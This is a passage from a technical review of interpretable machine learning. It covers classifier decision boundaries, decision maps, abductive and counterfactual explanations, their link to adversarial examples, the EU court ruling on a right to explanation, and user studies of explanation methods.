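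These theorems concern worst-case networks. Weng and colleagues' own algorithms guaranteed distances within a factor of two or three of the exact answer on small networks, and took under a minute on networks with more than 10,000 neurons. The exact distance is easy to find for some inputs. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the boundary implied by an input's own linear formula is closer than the edge of its linear region, then no other piece of the boundary is closer. A revised-lender applicant with an income of 3.7 and a debt of 6 is about 0.1 from the line 10·income − debt = 32 and 0.2 from the edge of the region, so that line is the nearest piece. The refused applicant is 0.9 from the line implied by their own formula but only 0.5 from the edge, so the theorem doesn't show whether that line is the nearest piece.

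### Boundaries around real photographs

A guaranteed distance describes how far away the boundary is but not its shape. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's shape around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. They also tested random mixtures of the directions they found.

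The boundary was close to the images in all of these directions, and its distance increased slowly and smoothly as the researchers added more. They conclude that inputs that fool a network are not the rare, isolated points that some others had proposed. In an ordinary network, the changes did not become visible until after the 50th direction. In networks with adversarial training, the boundary was flatter and farther away, and the changes became visible at about the 20th. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

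A complete description of the ordinary network's boundary near one photograph of a dog would have to include at least 50 independent changes that nobody can see and that words such as "ears" or "fur" do not describe. Flatness should make the boundary easier to describe, because a flat surface has a short formula, but the description would still have to include these changes. Adversarial training does not fully solve this. Paiton and colleagues found that it usually increased the variety of labels close to an image, and that these labels matched the image's meaning less well. Their search may have missed smaller changes, so the boundary could be even closer to the image than they report.

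### Drawing a map

If the boundary has no readable formula, a picture might do instead. Decision boundary maps show a classifier's regions as coloured areas on a flat image. Analysts make one as follows:

1. They project the data onto a flat chart, using a method that tries to keep similar inputs close together.
2. They train a second model, the inverse projection, to turn positions on the chart back into inputs.
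3. They use it to create an artificial input for every pixel of the map, including those where no real data landed.
4. They run the classifier on each artificial input and colour the pixel by the resulting label.

The lines between colours on a decision map show very little of the decision boundary. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) used flowers with three measurements each, so that they could draw the classifier's true regions in three dimensions. They then used the inverse projection to plot the map's pixels in the same space. For all three mapping techniques and all six classifiers they tried, the pixels formed a single curved surface that cut through the true boundary roughly at right angles, and the lines on the map showed only where the two surfaces crossed. One classifier, a decision tree, had a region in two separate parts,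 but only one of the three maps showed both.

Wang and Telea found that, however many features a classifier used, a map of its decision boundary showed essentially a two-dimensional surface in the feature space, except very close to the training examples. A map of a classifier for 784-pixel images therefore leaves out nearly all of that space. Wang and Telea still think such maps reflect a boundary's general properties well, such as whether it is smooth or jagged.

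*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users move the surface. They pick a place on the map and a target from the data, then pull the surface towards the target with a slider. A second setting controls how much of the surrounding surface moves too. This shows other parts of the space, but only one surface at a time, and the user has to decide where to look. The main demonstration is editing photographs, for example making a frowning dog smile, rather than checking a classifier.

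### Drawing the map from SHAP values

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) changes the first step by projecting the SHAP values of every training example instead of the inputs. Two pictures of a 2 in different colours may be far apart as lists of pixels, but if the classifier relies on similar features in both, their SHAP values should be close. The other steps stay the same, so SHAP affects only the map's layout, and its colours still come from running the classifier.

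Map accuracy is the share of examples that land on a pixel with the colour of their own predicted label.

| Data | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of map from inputs | Accuracy of map from SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-4 (aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

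The new map is much better on house numbers. The old one showed tiny, scattered areas, which could have led an engineer to blame the classifier even though it was right 95% of the time. On the other two datasets, the new map was about five points less accurate than the old one. Watkin and colleagues still prefer their CIFAR-4 map because its areas are less fragmented, but it gives more than half of the examples the wrong colour and could easily mislead someone.

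The map is tidy partly because SHAP satisfies completeness, so the layout already includes information about what the classifier decided. The artificial inputs are also a concern, because on CIFAR-4, images that were projected and then reconstructed did not resemble the originals with either method. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is useful because the map then shows how the classifier behaves farther from the data. But it also means that many of the map's colours show how the classifier labels images that don't depict anything in particular.

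The house-number map revealed a pattern that a person could describe. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate areas, and examples from them showed that the areas corresponded to brightness, such as light digits on a dark background and dark digits on a light one. Watkin and colleagues then removed brightness from the images of 3s and 7s and retrained, which raised accuracy by 1.3%. This gain may be misleading if they also filtered the test images, because deciding which images to filter requires knowing their labels, and the filtering would then reveal information about those labels to the classifier.

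The map took about 21 hours to compute, although a sample of 10,000 images gave a similar accuracy in three.

### Features that guarantee a label

Logical explanations can be exact without describing the whole boundary. Darwiche's method, for example, found conditions on age and BMI that would have guaranteed a person's yes. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped. In symbols, a set S guarantees the label of input v if

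F(x) = F(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in S.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives an example with four yes-or-no features, here called A, B, C and D. The classifier says yes in three cases:

- A and B are present.
- B, C and D are present.
- A and C are present and D is absent.

Suppose an input has C and D but not A or B. The classifier outputs "no". The absence of A and B is enough to guarantee this output, because each of the three cases requires A or B. The absence of B and the presence of D are also enough, because the first two cases require B and the third requires D to be absent. These are the only two abductive explanations, and neither includes C.

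Marques-Silva also lists the Shapley values for this input, with all 16 possible inputs as the baseline. They are −0.125 for A, −0.333 for B, +0.083 for C and 0 for D. D helps to guarantee the label but has an attribution of zero, while C never helps to guarantee it but has a positive attribution. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. They do mislead anyone who reads a zero as "irrelevant", because Shapley values measure average changes in the score, not whether a feature helps to guarantee the label.

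Abductive explanations work less well when features are numbers. The original lender refuses applicants when 2·income − debt is at most 4. The refused applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 4. Neither guarantees a refusal alone, because the lender would approve someone with the same income and no debt, or the same debt and a high income. The only abductive explanation is "an income of exactly 3 and a debt of exactly 4", which covers one point on the chart. A explanation that uses ranges, "an income of at most 4 and a debt of at least 4", also guarantees a refusal and covers more applicants, but it leaves out the person with an income of 5 and a debt of 8, whom the lender also refuses. Limits on separate features can only form a rectangle, so they can't follow a sloping boundary.

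### Certifying whole regions

Labbaf and colleagues allow conditions that relate features to one another. Their "space explanation" is any formula that guarantees a given label for every input that satisfies it. For the lender, "2·income − debt is at most 4" is a space explanation that covers every refusal. For a large network, the formula will usually cover only part of a decision region.

To find one, they translate the network into logical constraints and add two more, which require the input to have the values in question and the label to differ from the one the network gave. A program called a solver proves that these constraints can't all be true. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a condition that covers more than those exact input values but still rules out every other label.

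For the heart-attack network, most versions of the method gave formulas of about 51 inequalities in 0.04 seconds. Removing every unnecessary inequality took 8 to 17 seconds and left roughly four to six. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with 200 hidden neurons, the formulas usually had 209 inequalities, and attempts to shorten them ran out of time. A version that looks for the broadest condition gave formulas averaging 67,331 inequalities.

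The numbers 51 and 209 each equal the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival labels (50 + 1 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the formulas are close to what OpenBox would provide, with one inequality for the state of each neuron and one for each rival label.

Labbaf and colleagues describe their explanations as more meaningful than earlier ones, but they base the comparison on the regions' shapes and sizes, not on how well people understand them. Their explanations are more flexible and can follow a sloping boundary. For the heart-attack network, though, the abductive explanations averaged about eight conditions, each fixing the value of one measurement. A doctor might well find those easier to understand than 51 inequalities that can each combine several measurements, even though the abductive explanations cover far fewer patients.

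### Measuring readability by length

If short explanations are easier to understand, researchers can measure readability without recruiting participants. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) do this for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call a family of classifiers interpretable if there is a fixed number k such that every decision by every classifier in the family has an abductive explanation of at most k features.

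They prove that a classifier meets this standard for a given k exactly when both its yes region and its no region can be written as a k-DNF, a list of alternatives each combining at most k conditions. For example, "A and B, or C and D" is a 2-DNF. The output is no when at least one of A and B is missing and at least one of C and D is missing, which gives four alternatives of two conditions each. Every decision therefore has a two-feature explanation. A decision tree for the same rule would need a depth of four, so trees are not the only readable models, nor are they always the shortest.

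They also prove that if every decision has an explanation of at most k features, then at most k^k different explanations are enough for each label, or 2k^k in total, no matter how many features there are. For k = 2 that is eight explanations, which would fit on a card. For k = 7, roughly the number of things people can keep in mind, the limit is 1,647,086. The theorem therefore guarantees a readable global explanation only when k is very small. For larger k, a classifier could give everyone a short local explanation and still have far too many explanations for anyone to learn.

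Keeping explanations short can also reduce accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared decision trees with a new type of k-DNF on 11 datasets. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, the best model with k = 2 was right 65.7% of the time and the best with k = 6 was right 67.7% of the time, so shorter explanations reduced accuracy only slightly. On a dataset of noughts-and-crosses positions, the trees improved from 68.2% at k = 2 to 92.3% at k = 6, while the new models reached only 79.4%.

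### When a small tree exists

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a small decision tree can imitate a given classifier. The tree uses questions from a set chosen in advance, such as "Is income above 3?", and its size is measured by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. It only has to match the classifier on a large enough share of the data.

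They prove that for any classifier and any sufficiently simple kind of question, exactly one of the following is true:

- For some data, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get as close as one likes on any data, but no limit on their depth, even one that grows with the accuracy required, works for all data.
- A single fixed depth is enough for any data and any accuracy.

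Surprisingly, if a limit on tree depth that rises with the required accuracy works for all data, then a constant limit also works for all data, at every level of accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that determines whether a point is inside a circle. If the tree can test only the horizontal position, it can't distinguish points that are directly above one another, so the first case applies. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can approximate the circle with a polygon, but data crowded close to the circle will require more and more sides, which is the second case. If no data falls in a narrow ring just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside the ring and the third case applies. Eight sides are enough for a ring one tenth as wide as the circle's radius, and 23 are enough for a ring one hundredth as wide.

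The theorem guarantees that a tree exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the fixed depth can be enormous. A ReLU network's decision boundary has a finite number of flat pieces, so a tree that can split along any straight cut can reproduce it exactly. Every ReLU network therefore belongs to the third case, which Bressan and colleagues call "uniformly interpretable", even if the tree would need a million splits.

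The result also depends heavily on which questions are permitted. If each question can involve only one feature, as in most decision trees, the original lender's formula falls into the second case. The tree has to approximate a sloping line with a staircase, which needs more steps when many applicants are close to the line. If questions can combine features, the same formula needs only one, "Is 2·income − debt above 4?" But a tree for clothing pictures could then also consist of a single question, with 784 weights, which would be hard for people to read.

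### Whether short means understandable

Marques-Silva equates interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary, because no other rigorous definition seems to be available. Even decision trees can fail this standard. Suppose a tree for "A and B, or C and D" tests A first. For an input with C and D but not A, the path to the answer lists all three facts (not A, C and D), although C and D are enough. Cooper and colleagues still count shallow trees as interpretable, because a short explanation exists even if the path includes unnecessary facts.

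Explanation length is an even worse measure of readability for a classifier that outputs yes when an even number of its features are present. Changing any feature changes the output, so the only abductive explanation of any decision includes every feature. With 100 features, the explanation has 100 conditions, and Cooper and colleagues' measure gives the classifier the worst possible score. Yet one sentence describes the classifier completely, and anyone who can count could predict every output. Similarly, explaining a majority vote among 101 features takes 51 conditions, although people understand majority votes well.

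The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary allowed. A defender of the measure could reply that "even" and "majority" are extra concepts, and explanations made only of "and", "or" and "not" are indeed long. But people use a large vocabulary that doesn't match the one built into the measure. Because of this mismatch, a very short explanation can also be uninformative. A shopper learns nothing from an explanation that mentions just two pixels about why the classifier labels a coat as a pullover.

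Length is therefore a better reason to reject an explanation than to approve one. A doctor clearly won't follow 67,331 inequalities. It is much less clear whether a doctor could use four inequalities that each combine several measurements, and only a test with doctors would settle that.

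## Whether one point across the boundary is explanation enough

The whole boundary of a large network may be too complicated for anyone to read, but an applicant refused a loan needs only a small part of it. "With an income above 4, you would have got the loan" describes the lender's boundary at one place, in words the applicant already uses. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, is a compromise between publishing the whole boundary and dividing one score among the features.

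*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining the classifier's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, so it is compatible with a mechanistic explanation.

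### Finding the point

Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that makes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here x is the original input, f gives the score, y′ is the score they want and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close. They solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the score is close enough to y′.

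For the original lender, the target score is 0, and the refused applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 4. If d is the square of the straight-line distance, λ = 1 gives an income and a debt of about 3.67 each, with a score of −0.33. With λ = 10, the score is −0.04. As λ grows, the answer approaches an income of 3.8 and a debt of 3.6, which is the nearest point on the boundary, at a distance of 0.89. The lender refuses applicants exactly on the boundary, so this applicant would have to go slightly past it. If only one feature changed, the applicant would need an income above 4 or a debt below 2.

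Those last two answers give two points on the boundary, (4, 4) and (3, 2). Anyone who knows that the lender's formula is linear can draw the whole boundary through them, without a baseline. Lenders may not welcome this. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that giving people many varied explanations can eventually reveal a model that its owner wants to keep secret. For a deep network, though, two points reveal almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

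Finding the nearest point can also be extremely hard in a deep network, as the previous section explained. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, avoid the search by using a network whose layers can run backwards. The last layer is linear, so they can calculate the nearest boundary point among the network's internal features and convert it back into a picture. They define the explanation as the difference between the input and this point. When they moved a handwritten 8 to the boundary between 8 and 3, its left half faded, which most people would understand at once. However, the nearest point among the internal features may not correspond to the picture nearest the original.

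### What counts as close

The lender's advice depends on how it measures distance.

| Measure of distance | Closest change that reaches the line |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Raise income by 0.8 and cut debt by 0.4 |
| Sum of the changes | Raise income by 1 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's spread, if debt's spread is three times income's | Cut debt by 2 |

Wachter and colleagues recommend the third kind of measure, with each feature's spread calculated as the median distance of its values from their median. Adding up the changes without squaring them favours answers that alter only a few features, and such answers are easier to explain. But using the spread makes the advice depend on who else is in the data. For this applicant, the advice switches from income to debt when the spread of debts is more than twice the spread of incomes, even if neither the applicant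 nor the lender's formula has changed.

A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. When they used plain squared distances, one student would have had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Another student, with an above-average prediction, would have needed a grade average of −1.6. The exam scores covered a much wider range than the grades, so changes in grades counted as small. Adjusting for the spread of each feature brought the two grade averages to 2.9 and 3.5, with most of the change in the exam scores.

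Barocas and colleagues argue that statistics about the data cannot supply the right scale, because the difficulty of a change depends on the person and on how features are connected in real life. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and advises a rejected applicant to earn more. An applicant who takes a better-paid job goes back to zero months of employment, and the lender may refuse again. One who waits for a raise gains on both features and may need a smaller raise than the lender advised. The advice was correct about the classifier, but it assumed that income could change while everything else stayed the same.

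### Many true answers

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one loan applicant in an Australian credit dataset and reported that their explanations varied widely. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals.

Having several counterfactuals for one decision is less troubling than disagreement between attribution methods, because anyone with access to the classifier can check a counterfactual by running the altered input. Here, "an income above 4" and "a debt below 2" are both correct. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that having several explanations for one decision is not necessarily a problem, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied selection.

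Barocas and colleagues point out that partial disclosure gives the decision maker power to serve its own interests, because it chooses what to disclose. For example, a lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans could truthfully tell all applicants about their debts without ever mentioning their incomes.

A counterfactual can also mislead by leaving a feature out. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But the counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, so a white student might have wrongly concluded that race made no difference. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against treating a feature's absence from a counterfactual as evidence that it was irrelevant.

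An altered input can also contain changes that don't affect the decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an approved alternative that is identical to the closest one except that it also changes the applicant from a woman to a man. The classifier ignores gender, but the applicant would probably think it mattered. Requiring the closest alternative excludes such changes, so the choice of distance measure matters even to someone who only wants to understand the decision.

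Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two levels of guarantee a counterfactual can give. Weak validity requires the new values to change the label when the other features stay the same, while strong validity requires them to change it whatever values the other features take. An income of 4.5 is only weakly valid, because the lender would approve this applicant with a debt of 4 but not with a debt of 6. If debts cannot exceed 20, an income above 12 is strongly valid, but that is of little use to someone who earns 3.

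Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy strong validity, use only new feature values and still give an answer for every decision by every classifier. The even-number classifier from the previous section shows why with only two features. If an input has neither feature, adding one changes the label, but adding the other as well changes it back, so no new value can guarantee a different label. They also find that nearly all existing methods give reasons of a single type, which they call "local credulous sufficient reasons". An applicant can therefore rely on a counterfactual only for one altered application, and only while the lender keeps the same classifier.

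### Points that resemble no real case

The nearest point across the boundary may describe an impossible case. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, give the example of a 10-year-old with a PhD. With photographs, the smallest change that alters the label is usually invisible. Engineers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and they normally make one to attack or test a classifier, not to explain it.

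Wachter and colleagues describe such an altered image as "a counterfactual by a different name". They add that the usual methods for producing these images make tiny changes to many features, and that the results seem to lie just outside the range of real images.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, an attack called DeepFool changes the input by

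−f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

For the refused applicant this is 2 · (2, −1) / 5 = (0.8, −0.4), the change that Wachter and colleagues' method approaches. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two match at one particular setting of the trade-off between score and distance, but their formula for that setting is wrong. It would give the applicant an income of 3.64 and a debt of 3.68, with a score of −0.4, so the lender would still refuse. The match is exact only in the limit, as the weight on reaching the target score grows without bound.

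Restricting the search to realistic inputs does not distinguish explanations from attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search using a generative model, a network that produces realistic examples. If both use the same generative model and can change every feature, they solve the same problem.

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier read every handwritten digit correctly, it would have no adversarial examples, but a search starting from a 3 might still produce a counterfactual, a similar picture that really was a 9. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by whether the change is too small to notice, and uses such small changes in training to make a model more robust and its counterfactuals more plausible.

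In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, and think they differ in whether people can attach a meaning to what changed. An applicant can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in the brightness of pixel 412. They conclude that explaining deep networks will require interpreting the networks' internal layers. Freiesleben replies that other researchers have produced meaningful counterfactual images without interpreting those layers. The fading 8 is an intermediate case, because Zhuang and colleagues used the network's internal features without having to say what any of them meant.

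Both proposals rely on something besides the boundary. Freiesleben needs to know the correct label, which is a fact about the world, and Browne and Swift need to know what people understand. An invisible change that turns "dog" into "aeroplane" accurately shows where the boundary lies, so people who say that the boundary is the whole interpretation have no grounds for preferring the fading 8 unless they also apply a standard of comprehension.

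Researchers who want visible changes usually require the altered image to resemble real data, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. This makes the explanation more useful, but it may no longer show the nearest part of the boundary. The explanation also depends partly on the data or the generative model, so not every change in the picture was needed to change the classifier's output.

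### Retraining the last layer

Advice based on one point on the boundary is only as stable as the boundary. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) froze networks that had already learned to represent images or text, then trained a new last layer several times on the same data, varying only its random starting point. For each version, they recorded how often a search within a fixed distance and a limited number of steps found a change of label.

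| Data | Frozen network | Largest difference in accuracy | Largest difference in search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits | ViT | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Gemou and colleagues tested 23 combinations of data and network. Success rates differed by 6 to 59 percentage points, with a median of 22, while accuracy differed by at most three points in all but one case. For the film reviews, two versions with the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point could differ by 33 points in how often a nearby change of label was found.

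Some of this variation may come from the search itself, because each step moves the input in proportion to the last layer's weights for the rival class. Doubling all the weights and constants would make every step twice as long without moving the boundary, so the search could succeed more often. A further experiment by Gemou and colleagues is more convincing because they estimated the distance to the boundary directly, with a formula that barely depends on the weights' overall size. Varying the penalty on large weights changed this distance but hardly changed accuracy, and the search succeeded less often where the boundary was farther away.

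The experiments used only linear last layers and altered the networks' internal representations, not the images or texts, so an altered point may not correspond to any real review or X-ray. Even so, a lender should not assume that its old advice still holds after retraining just because the new model is equally accurate. Barocas and colleagues list the model's stability among the assumptions people easily overlook. An applicant who spends a year paying off debt on the lender's advice may find that the decision boundary has moved.

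### Importance scores, counterfactuals and typical cases

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that no single kind of explanation is enough for tabular data. In their account, importance scores such as SHAP values identify the features that matter, which they compare to the axes of a chart. Counterfactuals show where the decision changes, and prototypes, which are typical examples of a class or typical combinations of a few features, show where real cases lie.

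The refused applicant's income and debt each have an attribution of −2 relative to the average applicant. This shows that both features counted, but not how far either has to move. The counterfactual, with an income of 3.8 and a debt of 3.6, gives a distance, but the lender may never have had a borrower like that. A typical approved borrower, say with an income of 6 and a debt of 2, would help by showing the kind of applicant the lender does approve.

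Prototypes are also incomplete, because they don't show exactly where the boundary is. The original and revised lenders would both approve that borrower and refuse someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 5. But the refused applicant who owes 4 would need an income above 4 to be approved by the original lender, and above 3.6 to be approved by the revised one. Even together, the three kinds of explanation would not distinguish a formula from a lookup table with the same scores.

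The case for combining them is sensible, but it rests on geometry and earlier psychology research, not on a test of the combination. Karolczak and Stefanowski also acknowledge that nobody has yet successfully extracted prototypes made of a few features from tabular data, though they recommend this kind of prototype most.

### What the Court of Justice requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since ruled that it does contain one, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal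 weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this had to include the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending her a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still explain the calculation even if it is complex.

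The judgment is more cautious about counterfactuals. The Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This wording permits such an explanation without requiring it, and leaves the decision to the national court. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that such an explanation "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment does not mention the nearest point, a measure of distance or how many alternatives a company should give, so a lender would still have to make the choices that changed the advice in the table above.

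Of the four views, the judgment most favours the one that ties interpretation to human comprehension. A formula determines the whole boundary and a record of every step describes the mechanism, but the Court accepts neither as an explanation if the person cannot follow it. The explanation must also describe what the company actually did, so a clear but false reason would fail. This is close to the compromise of requiring truth and understanding separately, with a counterfactual as one possible way to meet both. The lender's own formula might even pass, because it is fairly simple.

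The judgment settles what a company owes to someone like CK under one article of one regulation. The Court reads that article as intended to let people challenge decisions about themselves, and an engineer repairing the scoring program has other needs. The Court also distinguishes between audiences. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

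American credit law also shows that whether a counterfactual is enough depends on the legal question. The law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues report that, under one officially suggested method, a lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. This method is much closer to a feature attribution with an average baseline than to a counterfactual. For the refused applicant, income and debt would tie at −2, and the notice would not have to mention that an income above 4 would have been enough for approval.

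## Which explanations help people predict a model

A loan officer who understands the lender's classifier should be able to predict its decision on the next application. In most experiments on comprehension, researchers therefore show people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's output, and count how often they are right.

### How to test comprehension

The two main tests of whether people can predict a model adapt Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward and counterfactual simulation. In the forward test, people study explained examples and then predict the output for new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they see one explained decision and predict the output for an altered version of that input, rather than saying what would have to change to get a different output. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) treats both as measures of how well people understand the model's decision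 boundary. This is fair because people predict only labels, but a good score doesn't show that they know how the model produces those labels. Someone could correctly predict every one of the lender's decisions without knowing whether its program used a formula or a lookup table.

It is easy to run such a test badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took four precautions that they say no earlier study had combined:

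- They tested people on inputs whose explanations those people had not seen. LIME's display includes the probability the model is likely to have given, so anyone looking at the explanation of a test input can read off the answer.
- They first measured how well people could predict after seeing the same examples without explanations, because examples alone teach people something.
- They balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanations and gives the true label will otherwise score 90%.
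- They made people answer every question. When people can skip questions, an explanation that covers very few inputs can look good, because they answer only where it applies.

Many studies instead ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they think they understand the model. These ratings don't measure comprehension, because people can't tell whether their understanding of a model is right until they test it. An applicant might well give the highest rating to the lender's false explanation that they owed more than a year's income.

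### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two classifiers. The students had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

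Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of certain words, that makes the same prediction very likely whatever else changes. Prototype showed the typical case most similar to the input. The fourth, which Hase and Bansal call Decision Boundary, started from the input and changed one feature or word at a time until the label flipped. It showed the difference between the two classes' scores at each step. Composite combined all four.

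The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins. The first two columns and the last two sort the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
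| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income records. Only two of the 20 changes in accuracy are statistically significant, LIME's on income records and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would be expected to produce one significant result in 20 even if none of the five explanations helped, so the evidence is weak even for these two. Prototype is also itself a classifier, so students who saw its explanations were predicting a different model from the one LIME explained.

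The results also don't justify ranking LIME above the Decision Boundary display. LIME led by six points on income records, but the margins of error are nine and ten points. Students took 39 tests in all, with some taking two, so there were about four tests for each combination of dataset and explanation. The display showed only one route across the boundary, so someone who thinks the whole boundary is the interpretation could fairly object that no student saw all of it.

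Students rated Composite among the best explanations, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. More generally, their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test.

### Other tests with tables and images

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared LIME with SHAP. Participants answered questions about the model's predictions, studied explanations of correctly and incorrectly classified cases close to the decision boundary, then answered the same questions again. Scores improved significantly with LIME (p < 0.001) but not quite with SHAP (p = 0.055), and the LIME group finished with higher scores. The study concludes that explanations near the boundary help people understand a model, but some of the improvement could come from practice, since everyone answered the same questions twice. Testing whether closeness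 to the boundary matters would require another group that studied explanations of cases far from it.

In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues tested people on complete classifiers instead of explanations of single decisions. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), they asked 51 non-experts to classify cases using a decision table, a decision tree or a set of rules. People did significantly better with tables than with either of the others. All three formats can describe the same decision regions, so how well people can use a boundary depends partly on the format used to describe it.

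Results for images are mixed. In an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), heat maps of a model's attributions did not help people predict its answers to questions about pictures. *I-CEE* (2023), by contrast, tailored its explanations to what each user already knew, and people's accuracy at predicting a classifier of traffic signs rose by 11.5% (p = 0.007). In one test, the classifier had mislabelled six of the 15 images, and I-CEE's users predicted its answers on those six better than users of a rival method did. This is good evidence that they had learned something about the model, since relying on the correct labels would have produced wrong predictions. The benefit varied between datasets, though, and it is evidence for tailoring explanations rather than for using heat maps.

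### People who saw or drew a boundary

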